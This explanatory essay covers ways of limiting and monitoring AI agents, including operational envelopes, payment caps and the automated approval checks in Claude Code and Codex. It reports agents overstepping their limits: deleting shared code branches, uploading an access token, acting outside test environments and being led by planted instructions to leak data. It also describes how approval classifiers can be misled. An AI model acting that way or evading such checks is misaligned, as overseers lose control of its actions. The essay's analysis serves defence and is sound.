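Tuan and Sanyal combine limits of several kinds in what they call an agent operational envelope, the space within which an organisation has certified an agent to operate. They define it as a tuple, an ordered list of five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial company.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
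| Π, permissions | Actions the agent may take | Flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report, escalate; it may not approve loans or trade |
| Σ, domain | Subjects the agent may reason about | Money laundering, customer identity, sanctions |
| Φ, safety properties | Invariants, meaning conditions that must always hold | Never tell a customer about a suspicious-activity report |
| Γ, governance rules | Regulations that bind its decisions | Named US financial regulations and guidance |
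| Λ, autonomy level | How independently it may act, from 0 to 3 | Level 2: acts alone within its limits and escalates when uncertain |

A run of the agent is a sequence of states s and actions a. The run complies with the envelope if and only if, at every step i:

- aᵢ ∈ Π
- domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ
- φ(sᵢ) is true for every φ in Φ
- γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) is true for every γ in Γ

A run passes only if every action is on the permitted list, every step stays within the permitted subjects, every safety property holds throughout, and no action breaks a rule. If an agent that isn't allowed to approve loans takes 999 proper steps and then approves one, the whole run fails.

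This test doesn't include the autonomy level, so an agent that should have escalated a doubtful case but carried on could still comply, unless a rule in Γ required the escalation.

The test also checks one step at a time, which doesn't suit every rule. Another of Tuan and Sanyal's example rules requires that a transaction above $10,000 eventually lead to a report. No single step breaks this rule, because the agent could still file the report later. They express such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and propose a monitor that evaluates the record so far and may have to return "inconclusive".

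Defining an envelope doesn't enforce it. The software gate that would keep uncertified agents out of production is a proposed design, and the paper's experiments compare ways of generating test scenarios but don't measure how well an envelope constrains agents in use. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

### Two limits at the refund desk

Suppose the shop allows at most $200 per refund and $30,000 a day. The payment service pays a refund only if both of these are true:

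refund ≤ $200

paid so far today + refund ≤ $30,000

Customers make 10,000 requests a month averaging $80, or about $26,700 on an average day, so the daily cap leaves about 12% to spare. The table shows how the two limits would deal with different faults.

| Fault | Size of the problem | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The AI confuses cents with dollars and tries to pay $8,000 on an $80 order | About $2.7 million a day | The $200 limit blocks the payments |
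| The AI pays the same $80 refund over and over | No natural end | Payments stop at $30,000 that day |
| 1% of decisions are wrong, and half of those are wrongful payments | $4,000 a month | None |
| Fraudsters file 41 false claims of $80 a day, and the AI pays them all | About $98,000 a month | None |
| The AI refuses every customer | Up to $800,000 a month withheld | None |

Under these limits, no more than $30,000 a day can leave the shop through the payment service, whatever the model does. The owner can rely on this without knowing how the model works. But small wrong refunds still go through, as they would under a cap at the order price. Wrongful refusals don't count towards either limit, so an AI that refused every refund would stay within both.

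The daily cap is also much weaker over longer periods. Thirty days at the cap come to $900,000, more than customers request in a month. The worst possible loss is the cap multiplied by the number of days until somebody notices the fault, so it also depends on monitoring.

### Operational design domains in vehicles

Engineers in other fields have set limits of this kind for decades. Carmakers, for example, define an operational design domain for each automated driving system. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard set of terms for driving automation, defines this domain as the conditions in which a system is designed to function, such as the area, weather, time of day and type of road. In one of its examples, a vehicle drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

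The domain also determines which conditions the evidence about a vehicle covers, since tests on a dry military base show little about how it would drive on a motorway in snow. According to guidance from the University of York, developers who can't demonstrate sufficient safety within the defined conditions may have to restrict those conditions further. The vehicle must also detect when the conditions no longer hold and reach a safe state.

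*J3016* calls this state a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. With Level 3 automation, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals them to. At Level 4, the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself, for example by leaving the active lanes of a freeway before it stops.

The edge of the domain isn't always sharp. In another example from the standard, a system that needs visible lane markings copes with a short stretch where they are obscured, but asks the person to take over when a longer stretch follows. The driving system decides when a change in conditions matters, so this limit is weaker than a payment limit, which doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

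*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that nobody has generalised these domains beyond vehicles and proposes doing so, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The difficulty is measuring whether a system is still inside its domain. A vehicle can measure its speed and position, and the refund AI can check the price and date of an order, but no sensor reports whether a receipt is genuine or whether someone has planted instructions in a message. An agent could therefore leave its intended domain without any software registering the change.

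### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter over Arizona. The aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the event to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a system while it operates and changes unsafe commands before they take effect.

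The Simplex architecture is a common form of runtime assurance. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller that has not been proved safe normally runs the system. If letting it run is no longer acceptable, a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller.

The monitor has to switch before the system reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking can save it. They therefore distinguish permitted states, in which the car hasn't hit the wall, from safe states, in which it can still stop. For a car at speed v with maximum braking a, a state at distance d from the wall is safe if:

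d ≥ v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that applied the brakes with 20 metres left would be too late, even though the car was still in a permitted state.

This approach is attractive for AI because the safety proof doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't get harder as that controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they replace the controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex-style layer for the same reason, to restrict a learned controller that nobody can fully verify. The approach therefore suits a language model, which is hard to verify and which its supplier may replace every few months.

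But the proof needs a measured state, an accurate model of how that state changes, and a fallback that works from any state in which the switch might happen. The guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) says that a provably safe fallback can be difficult to build even for physical machines, and proposes a version of the Simplex architecture that stays safe even if the fallback controller is faulty.

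Language-model agents often lack all three. Suppose an agent is moving the shop's customer records to a new database. The relevant state includes which records it has copied, which programs have switched to the new database and what changes customers have made in the meantime. There is no formula like the one for braking to calculate when it is too late to go back. Stopping halfway may be worse than finishing, because it leaves neither database complete. A safe fallback would be a tested procedure for restoring the old database, which someone has to write before the agent starts. If the agent has already emailed the records to the wrong person, no fallback exists.

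Refunds are much easier because the payment service has access to the amount and the day's total, and it can put a request in the clerk's queue at any point before payment without making anything worse.

Hobbs and colleagues also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller alone would meet the requirements. If the shop can settle most requests with a fixed rule, such as refunding any unopened item returned within 30 days, it may not need an AI with elaborate limits for those requests.

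### Trading halts

Stock exchanges use limits that respond to the state of the whole market. Exchanges in the United States adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. These rules halt trading for a short time or close the exchange early after a severe fall in prices, which gives traders time to gather information. Hobbs and colleagues note that current regulations set three levels, based on falls in the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

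A halt doesn't require anybody to know which trades are mistaken. The refund desk could likewise pause all payments when an hour's refunds reach three times the usual amount. This might catch a fault after a few thousand dollars instead of $30,000, but fraudsters who spread their claims evenly would still avoid it.

Trading halts work because everyone accepts the same measurement, the exchange can stop all trading on its own market, and investors can usually tolerate a pause. An agent that works across email, cloud storage and a payment service has no equivalent of the exchange. Each service can block only the actions that go through it, and none has a complete record of what the agent did. Some work also can't safely be paused, such as ranking a hospital's emergency patients by urgency, unless staff are ready to take over at once.

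### Missing cases and harmful combinations

Limits cover only what their designers thought of. The shop might cap card refunds at $200 and forget that the AI can also issue store credit. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge this problem in their method, which derives tests from an ontology, a structured description of a business and the rules that apply to it. The tests systematically miss any regulation left out of the description. On average, they covered 48.3% of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements, while the framework calls for at least 95%.

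A permitted action can also produce a wrong result. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It missed two matches because a faulty conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Limiting the agent's actions wouldn't have prevented this, since comparing names and reporting the result was its job.

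Harm can also come from a series of permitted steps. The refund AI could get around the $200 limit on a $450 order by paying three refunds of $150. If no rule limits the total per order, every step stays within the envelope. The agent that sent raw invoice rows to an approved auditor exploited the same kind of gap, since it had permission to copy the rows and to send the file.

The shop can close the refund gap with a rule that adds up all refunds on an order, but each such rule covers only one combination that somebody foresaw. An agent with ten permitted actions has 1,000 possible sequences of three steps and 100,000 of five, not counting differences in amount or recipient.

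Restricting an agent's access to data rules out many combinations of data and actions at once. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* proposes creating separate agents for specific tasks and giving each one only the data it needs. If the agent that writes to the auditor receives the invoice totals but not the individual rows, it can't send the rows, even if someone plants instructions to do so in a vendor's note. The organisation still has to stop the agents from passing the rows to one another.

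Limits may also fail in practice. In 2026, agents from more than one AI laboratory acted outside their intended test environments. An organisation therefore has to test its limits as well as its AI. Before launch and after every change, the shop should try to pay $201, split a refund, exceed the daily cap from two accounts at once and alter the cap with the AI's own credentials.

### Limits that people switch off

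Tight limits stop more harmful actions, but they also stop more harmless ones, and people respond by removing the limits. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. They would then lose its protection in a real dive.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. To find out what pilots would regard as interference, researchers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

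The refund desk faces the same choice. If 500 requests totaling about $40,000 arrive the day after a holiday, the $30,000 cap leaves about 125 customers waiting, even if the AI makes no mistakes. After a few such days, a manager might raise the cap to $100,000 and forget about it. The complaints would stop, and nobody would see any harm until something went badly wrong. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a similar pattern, in which excess access rights persist because the people and programs that hold them rarely use them.

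The paper argues that useful agents need authority that can change. Auto GCAS allows for this with a second mode, which pilots can select for low flying and which has smaller safety margins and gives less protection. The shop could let a manager raise the $30,000 cap to $45,000 for one day, and the payment service would restore the original limit at midnight.

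## Automated checks in place of a human approver

A payment service can check a refund against a $200 limit, but whether an action is acceptable often depends on what somebody asked for. A coding agent is right to delete a folder when the user tells it to, but the same command destroys the user's work if they asked only for a list of the folder's contents. A fixed rule treats both cases the same because it checks only the command. The developer could ban deletion, which makes the agent less useful, or have a person approve every deletion, which brings back the weaknesses of direct supervision.

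Some AI companies now use a second AI model in place of a human approver. The model compares each proposed action with the user's request, then allows or blocks the action. Engineers call this model a classifier because it sorts actions into categories.

Anthropic built an automated check in response to incidents recorded in an internal log. Claude had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change a production database. In each case Claude was trying to help but went further than the user intended, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

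### The order of checks in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, a setting that lets Claude Code act without the user approving each action. The published design has three tiers.

The first tier always allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search. It also allows actions the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broader rules that would let any code run, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from the check.

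The second tier allows edits to files inside the project folder. The user can review these edits later and undo them through version control, so Anthropic decided not to slow down routine coding by checking each one.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A fast filter first gives a single yes or no, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass. If the filter blocks one, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict decides whether the action goes ahead.

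The classifier has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data irreversibly, disabling logs or sending internal data to outsiders. It also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. Its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Anthropic adds in its later documentation that the user must name the specific thing at risk when giving permission. For example, a user who wants the agent to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, has to name the branch.

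### Why the check doesn't include the agent's reasoning

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations and tool outputs. An agent can generate persuasive reasons for a bad action, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved it earlier, which could sway the classifier's verdict.

Planted instructions enter through tool output. For example, a vendor's note led an agent to send raw invoice rows to an auditor when the user had asked for summary totals. A classifier that never receives the note can't follow it, but can still block the message because the command that copied the rows doesn't match the user's request.

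One drawback is that the classifier lacks some facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation after comparing versions of the classifier. Adding the agent's explanations and tool output made the results worse on its test set of overeager actions. Without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

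Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the system. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), its paper on the tests, treats how much information the automated check should receive as an open question. More context helps the check judge an action, but it can also contain planted instructions. Anthropic has since given the check selected facts that Claude Code collects itself, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

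### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not try to bypass the block. A mistaken block therefore usually means one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again.

This fallback requires a person at the keyboard. In the March design, an unattended run ended when it reached either threshold. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude keeps working and nothing ends the session. An agent could therefore still be trying other actions hours after its twentieth refusal.

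Users can also set boundaries in conversation. If a user writes "don't push until I've reviewed this", the classifier blocks pushes that its default rules would allow. But the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the boundary is lost if Claude Code removes that message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any boundary that must hold.

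### Error rates and what they would mean for refunds

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. A miss is a harmful action that the check allows.

| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 8.5% false stops | 0.4% false stops |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% misses | 17% misses |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% misses | 5.7% misses |

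The second stage makes the check usable. The filter alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, while the full check blocked about 40. However, the second stage also lets through some harmful actions that the filter had caught.

The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is imprecise. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to choose between versions of the classifier, so the miss rate could be higher on new cases.

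In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the refund shop applied a check with these rates to its AI's decisions. The check would stop 83 of the month's 100 wrong decisions and miss 17. It would also block about 40 of the 9,900 correct ones. A clerk who spent ten minutes on each of the 123 blocked cases would need about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for reading every draft. Two thirds of the blocked cases would contain a real error, so errors would no longer be rare among the cases the clerk reviewed.

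If the AI improved and made only 10 errors a month, the check would stop about 8 of them but still block 40 correct decisions, so five out of six stops would be false.

There is no reason to expect the same rates for refunds, though, because Anthropic measured how well the classifier recognises coding actions that go beyond a user's instructions. A refund on a forged receipt is what the customer asked for, and it stays within the shop's rules. A check that receives only the request and the proposed payment cannot detect the forgery.

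### Later tests by Anthropic and its contractors

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the classifier again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

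That figure covers both the attacks Apollo had shared and those it had held back. On the held-back set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. If the old version missed 12% of that set too, the new one would have missed nearly 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Apollo's account includes no error rates. Anthropic's includes no false-stop rate for the strengthened version, which may also block more harmless actions.

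Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

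This is the only published comparison of the two modes in real use, and it has serious selection problems. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If Anthropic's systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the auto mode percentage would be lower even with no difference in harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those who followed Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure by hand would have put the most dangerous work in the manual group. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that switching a given user to auto mode would reduce harm.

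### Independent tests

Anthropic is again evaluating its own product, so outside tests matter. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similar jobs belong to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe ones (81%).

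Part of the reason is the second tier, which allows file edits inside the project without sending them to the classifier. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. But even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic collected ordinary overreach. Their test also predates the August improvements. Still, it shows that the miss rate can vary greatly with the kind of work, and an organisation whose requests are often vague should expect a rate above 17%.

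*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that human reviewers also face: the text of a command may not reveal its effect. The command "make clean" removes temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file the command refers to. The paper's alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network access. A model then compares the recorded effects with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

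Wu and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode on 682 tasks, and 14.8% ended in a harmful outcome. Replacing auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, reduced this to 10.0%. On a second set of tasks, where the command's text gave no sign of the harm, the rate fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so their figures are a better guide to the design than to the product Anthropic ships. The evaluation is also not independent, since they built Caper.

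The most useful comparison varied only the evidence given to the approving model. The model blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked the same as harmful ones when it had to predict their effects, but only 1.0% when it received the observed effects. Many false stops may therefore come from missing facts rather than excessive caution. But testing a command in a copy first works only if its effects stay inside the copy. An email sent to a customer during the test can't be taken back, and a program may behave differently the second time it runs.

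### OpenAI's version

OpenAI added a similar check to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment with fixed limits on file and network access, and has to ask before doing anything outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes how a separate reviewing agent answers those requests in place of the user.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
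|---|---|---|
| Runs without a check | Reading, pre-approved actions, edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Information given to the check | User's messages and agent's actions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, actions and tool output |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Misses on overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

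The two companies used different test cases, so the last row doesn't show that OpenAI's check is better. OpenAI gives its reviewer the tool output that Anthropic withholds, and lets it look up missing facts. Neither company shows its reviewer the agent's private reasoning.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates automated approval with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox, which applies fixed limits, handled 9,280 of them. A reviewer model judged the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the refused actions, so a person had to deal with only 3.

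Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security. They add that it isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act entirely within the sandbox.

### One model vouching for another

The reasons for doubting an agent can also apply to the classifier that checks it. In March, Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which users could also choose as the agent, so in some sessions one copy of a model was checking another. If the model mistakes a shared database for a test copy when it proposes an action, a second copy may make the same mistake when it reviews that action. Measured error rates include these shared mistakes only if someone has noticed them and put them in a test. Using a classifier therefore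 replaces the need to trust the agent with a need to trust the classifier and whoever wrote the tests.

Using a separate model as the reviewer helps with overeager behaviour, where the agent goes too far. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task tends to treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer has no task to finish. Separation helps less with honest mistakes, because both models may lack the same fact.

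Defenders of automated checks also argue that the checks should be compared with how people actually review. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the check stopped 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. This is a strong argument for automated checks when users approve almost everything, but Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

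The comparison also leaves out how many dangerous commands agents attempt. The testers missed about eight times as large a share of these commands as the automated check did, so if agents attempted eight times as many under the check, just as many would get through. No published evidence suggests an increase that large. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But auto mode is meant to let agents run longer and in greater numbers, so total harm could rise even as the miss rate falls.

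Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, objects that a human approver is not the only alternative to a model. Willison trusts a sandbox that deterministically restricts access to files and the network far more than protection that depends on a prompt. This is right wherever somebody can write the limit down, and OpenAI's figures suggest that fixed limits can cover most of an agent's work. Each remaining action must either go to a model or a person for approval or be refused.

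### From an option to the default

*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement of March 2026, called the mode a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans defaulted to auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic's current documentation describes auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, and warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

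Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes infrastructure by hand, but this advice helps only people who know about it and switch modes. A default also reaches people who never weighed the risks. Some experienced users do take such precautions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each action by hand when a session touches production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

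Gusto also found that about 10% of its sessions included a refusal, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is effective. It may be, but false stops alone could produce that figure. At a false-stop rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to find out which refusals were justified.

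## Performance monitoring: judging a process by its results

Approvals, limits and automated checks work before an action takes effect. Performance monitoring comes afterwards and can show how often the process goes wrong, including in ways nobody thought to limit.

### From checking everything to auditing a sample

Engin describes a "verification to delegation" threshold, where people stop verifying every output and rely mainly on statistical checks of a sample. In Engin's example, a tax authority stops reviewing every decision an algorithm makes and starts auditing only some of them. Healthcare tends to cross this threshold later than finance because it tolerates less risk, though Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is a medical example of the shift. Engin says an organisation that crosses the threshold needs a valid sampling method, a performance benchmark that justifies selective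 checks, triggers that bring back full review, and regular adjustment of the sampling rate.

The shop first has to define an error at the refund desk. It might count any decision that its written policy doesn't support, given everything a clerk can find out about the order. It should count wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately, because the shop loses money on the first and customers lose money on the second.

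A plausible definition of a bad result can still mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal reports of crashes involving self-driving vehicles. Only the self-driving vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed one in 159. Jang attributes this to operators towing a vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Treating a tow as the sign of a serious crash would therefore count many minor ones.

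Next, the shop draws a random sample from all its decisions. The 500 cases that the clerk already reviews can't serve as the sample, because the shop chose them for being large or hard to match to an order. Their error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate among the other 9,500.

Someone then grades each sampled case, preferably without seeing the AI's verdict, since graders are as prone to automation bias as approvers. The shop compares the error rate with a limit it set beforehand. It has to use a rate rather than a count because a process that handles more cases makes more errors even if its quality stays the same. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that recorded incidents with self-driving cars rose slightly over time while incidents per mile fell, although neither trend was statistically significant.

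Finally, somebody has to act if the error rate exceeds the limit, for example by sending all refunds of one kind back to the clerk. Even a shop with a legal duty to monitor has to decide in advance who may do this. An audit of 200 cases a month finds only about 2 of the month's 100 errors, so it is useful mainly if the shop also acts on the other 98 and on next month's errors.

### What a clean sample supports

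Suppose a clerk grades n randomly drawn cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that any one case is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop can rule out any error rate that would make a clean sample very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest rate it can't rule out satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

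p ≈ 3 / n

According to the statistical rule of three, if n independent cases contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that a process with a higher error rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time.

If the shop grades 300 refund cases and finds no errors, that supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%. At ten minutes a case, the grading takes 50 hours. To support a claim of "below 1 in 10,000", the shop would need 30,000 cases without an error. It receives that many requests in three months, so it would have to grade every request in that period instead of a sample, which would take 5,000 hours.

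The test is also hard to pass. A refund AI with an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would handle 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. If it makes one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the shop needs about 475 cases to support the same claim.

Graders miss errors too. If the clerk recognises only 70% of them, 300 apparently clean cases support a claim that the error rate is below 1.4%, not 1%. The cases also have to be independent. If the AI misreads every receipt from one supplier, its errors will cluster, and 300 cases from a single afternoon could miss them all.

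### Noticing a change

Most monitoring is instead meant to detect when a process that used to be good enough gets worse. This is difficult because error counts vary by chance. In a sample of 200 a month, a 1% error rate produces two errors on average, but four or more appear in about 14% of months even if the process hasn't changed. A manager who investigated every such month would have one or two false alarms a year.

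The same rule would also miss real changes. If the error rate doubled to 2%, the sample would contain four errors on average, but 43% of months would still have three or fewer. Larger changes are easier to detect. After the supplier's update raised the rate from 1% to 5%, the sample would contain ten errors on average and almost never fewer than four.

A cumulative-sum chart deals with small changes by adding up evidence from month to month. Factories have long used such charts to notice when a machine starts to drift. The formula is:

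Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of errors in this month's sample, and k is an allowance between the number expected normally and the number expected after the change the shop wants to detect. If the shop normally expects two errors and wants to detect a doubling to four, k can be 3. Each month, the shop adds xₜ − k to the running total S, and sets S to zero if the result is negative. It investigates when S reaches a chosen level h, such as 5.

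In this invented example, the error rate doubles in month 4:

| Month | True error rate | Errors in 200 cases | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1% | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2% | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2% | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2% | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2% | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2% | 5 | 6 |

No single month looks alarming, but S passes 5 in month 8. With these settings, the chart takes about five months on average to signal a doubling, and gives a false alarm about once in 16 years. If the shop waited for one month with seven or more errors, false alarms would be about as rare, but noticing the doubling would take nine months on average. Five months is still slow, but the shop can only shorten it much further by grading more cases or accepting more false alarms.

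### How long a fault can run

A limit on the refund desk's daily payments restricts the damage per day, and monitoring determines how many days it lasts:

worst loss = daily limit × days until the fault is noticed

At $30,000 a day, a fault the shop notices after three days can cost at most $90,000. The count of days includes any delay before somebody grades the case, reads the result and stops the process. If the shop draws its sample at the end of each month and takes a week to grade it, a fault that starts on the first can run for 37 days and cost $1.11 million.

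The shop can't lower the cap much without blocking ordinary refunds, but it can shorten the delay with almost no extra work. Grading about 50 cases a week takes roughly the same time as grading 200 a month, and software can compare each day's total with the usual amount.

Small faults leave more time for detection. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and half the extra errors are wrongful payments, the shop loses an extra $4,000 a month. The chart takes five months on average to detect the change, by which time the shop has lost $20,000 and wrongly withheld a similar sum from customers. A shop can survive that delay. A delay of several months is much harder to accept when the harm is a death, and deaths may also be too rare for a sample to measure.

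### Rare and severe harm

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked whether developers could demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars by driving them and counting crashes. They concluded that this would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

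The lower end of that range comes from the rule of three. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of ordinary city driving, or about one per 45 million miles, in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). A self-driving fleet would have to drive three times as far, about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

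A smaller improvement takes far longer to demonstrate, because the fleet will have fatal crashes too and researchers need enough of them to tell two similar rates apart. Assuming the same rate for human drivers, a fleet that was 20% safer would have to drive about 6.5 billion miles to give researchers an 80% chance of showing that it was safer at all. A fleet that was 5% safer would have to drive more than 100 billion.

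Teoh and colleagues also studied about 50 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo, with no fatal crashes. By the same arithmetic, this record is weak evidence about the risk of deaths. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so they would have none about a third of the time.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher replied that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and that the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose engineers start out 90% sure that a car's fatal-crash rate is a tenth of the human rate, and think the only other possibility is that it equals the human rate. After 50 million miles without a fatal crash, they should be 96% sure. If they start at 50%, they should end at 73%. The researcher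 accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence, which an outsider may doubt.

Kalra and Paddock recommended adaptable regulation and other ways to test safety. Simulation is one such way. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation of human crashes leaves out any crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

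### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 200 times as many as any developer had logged when Kalra and Paddock wrote that it was impossible to drive enough miles before release. Waymo accumulated most of its miles by running a public service, so passengers and other road users bore the risk while the company gathered the evidence.

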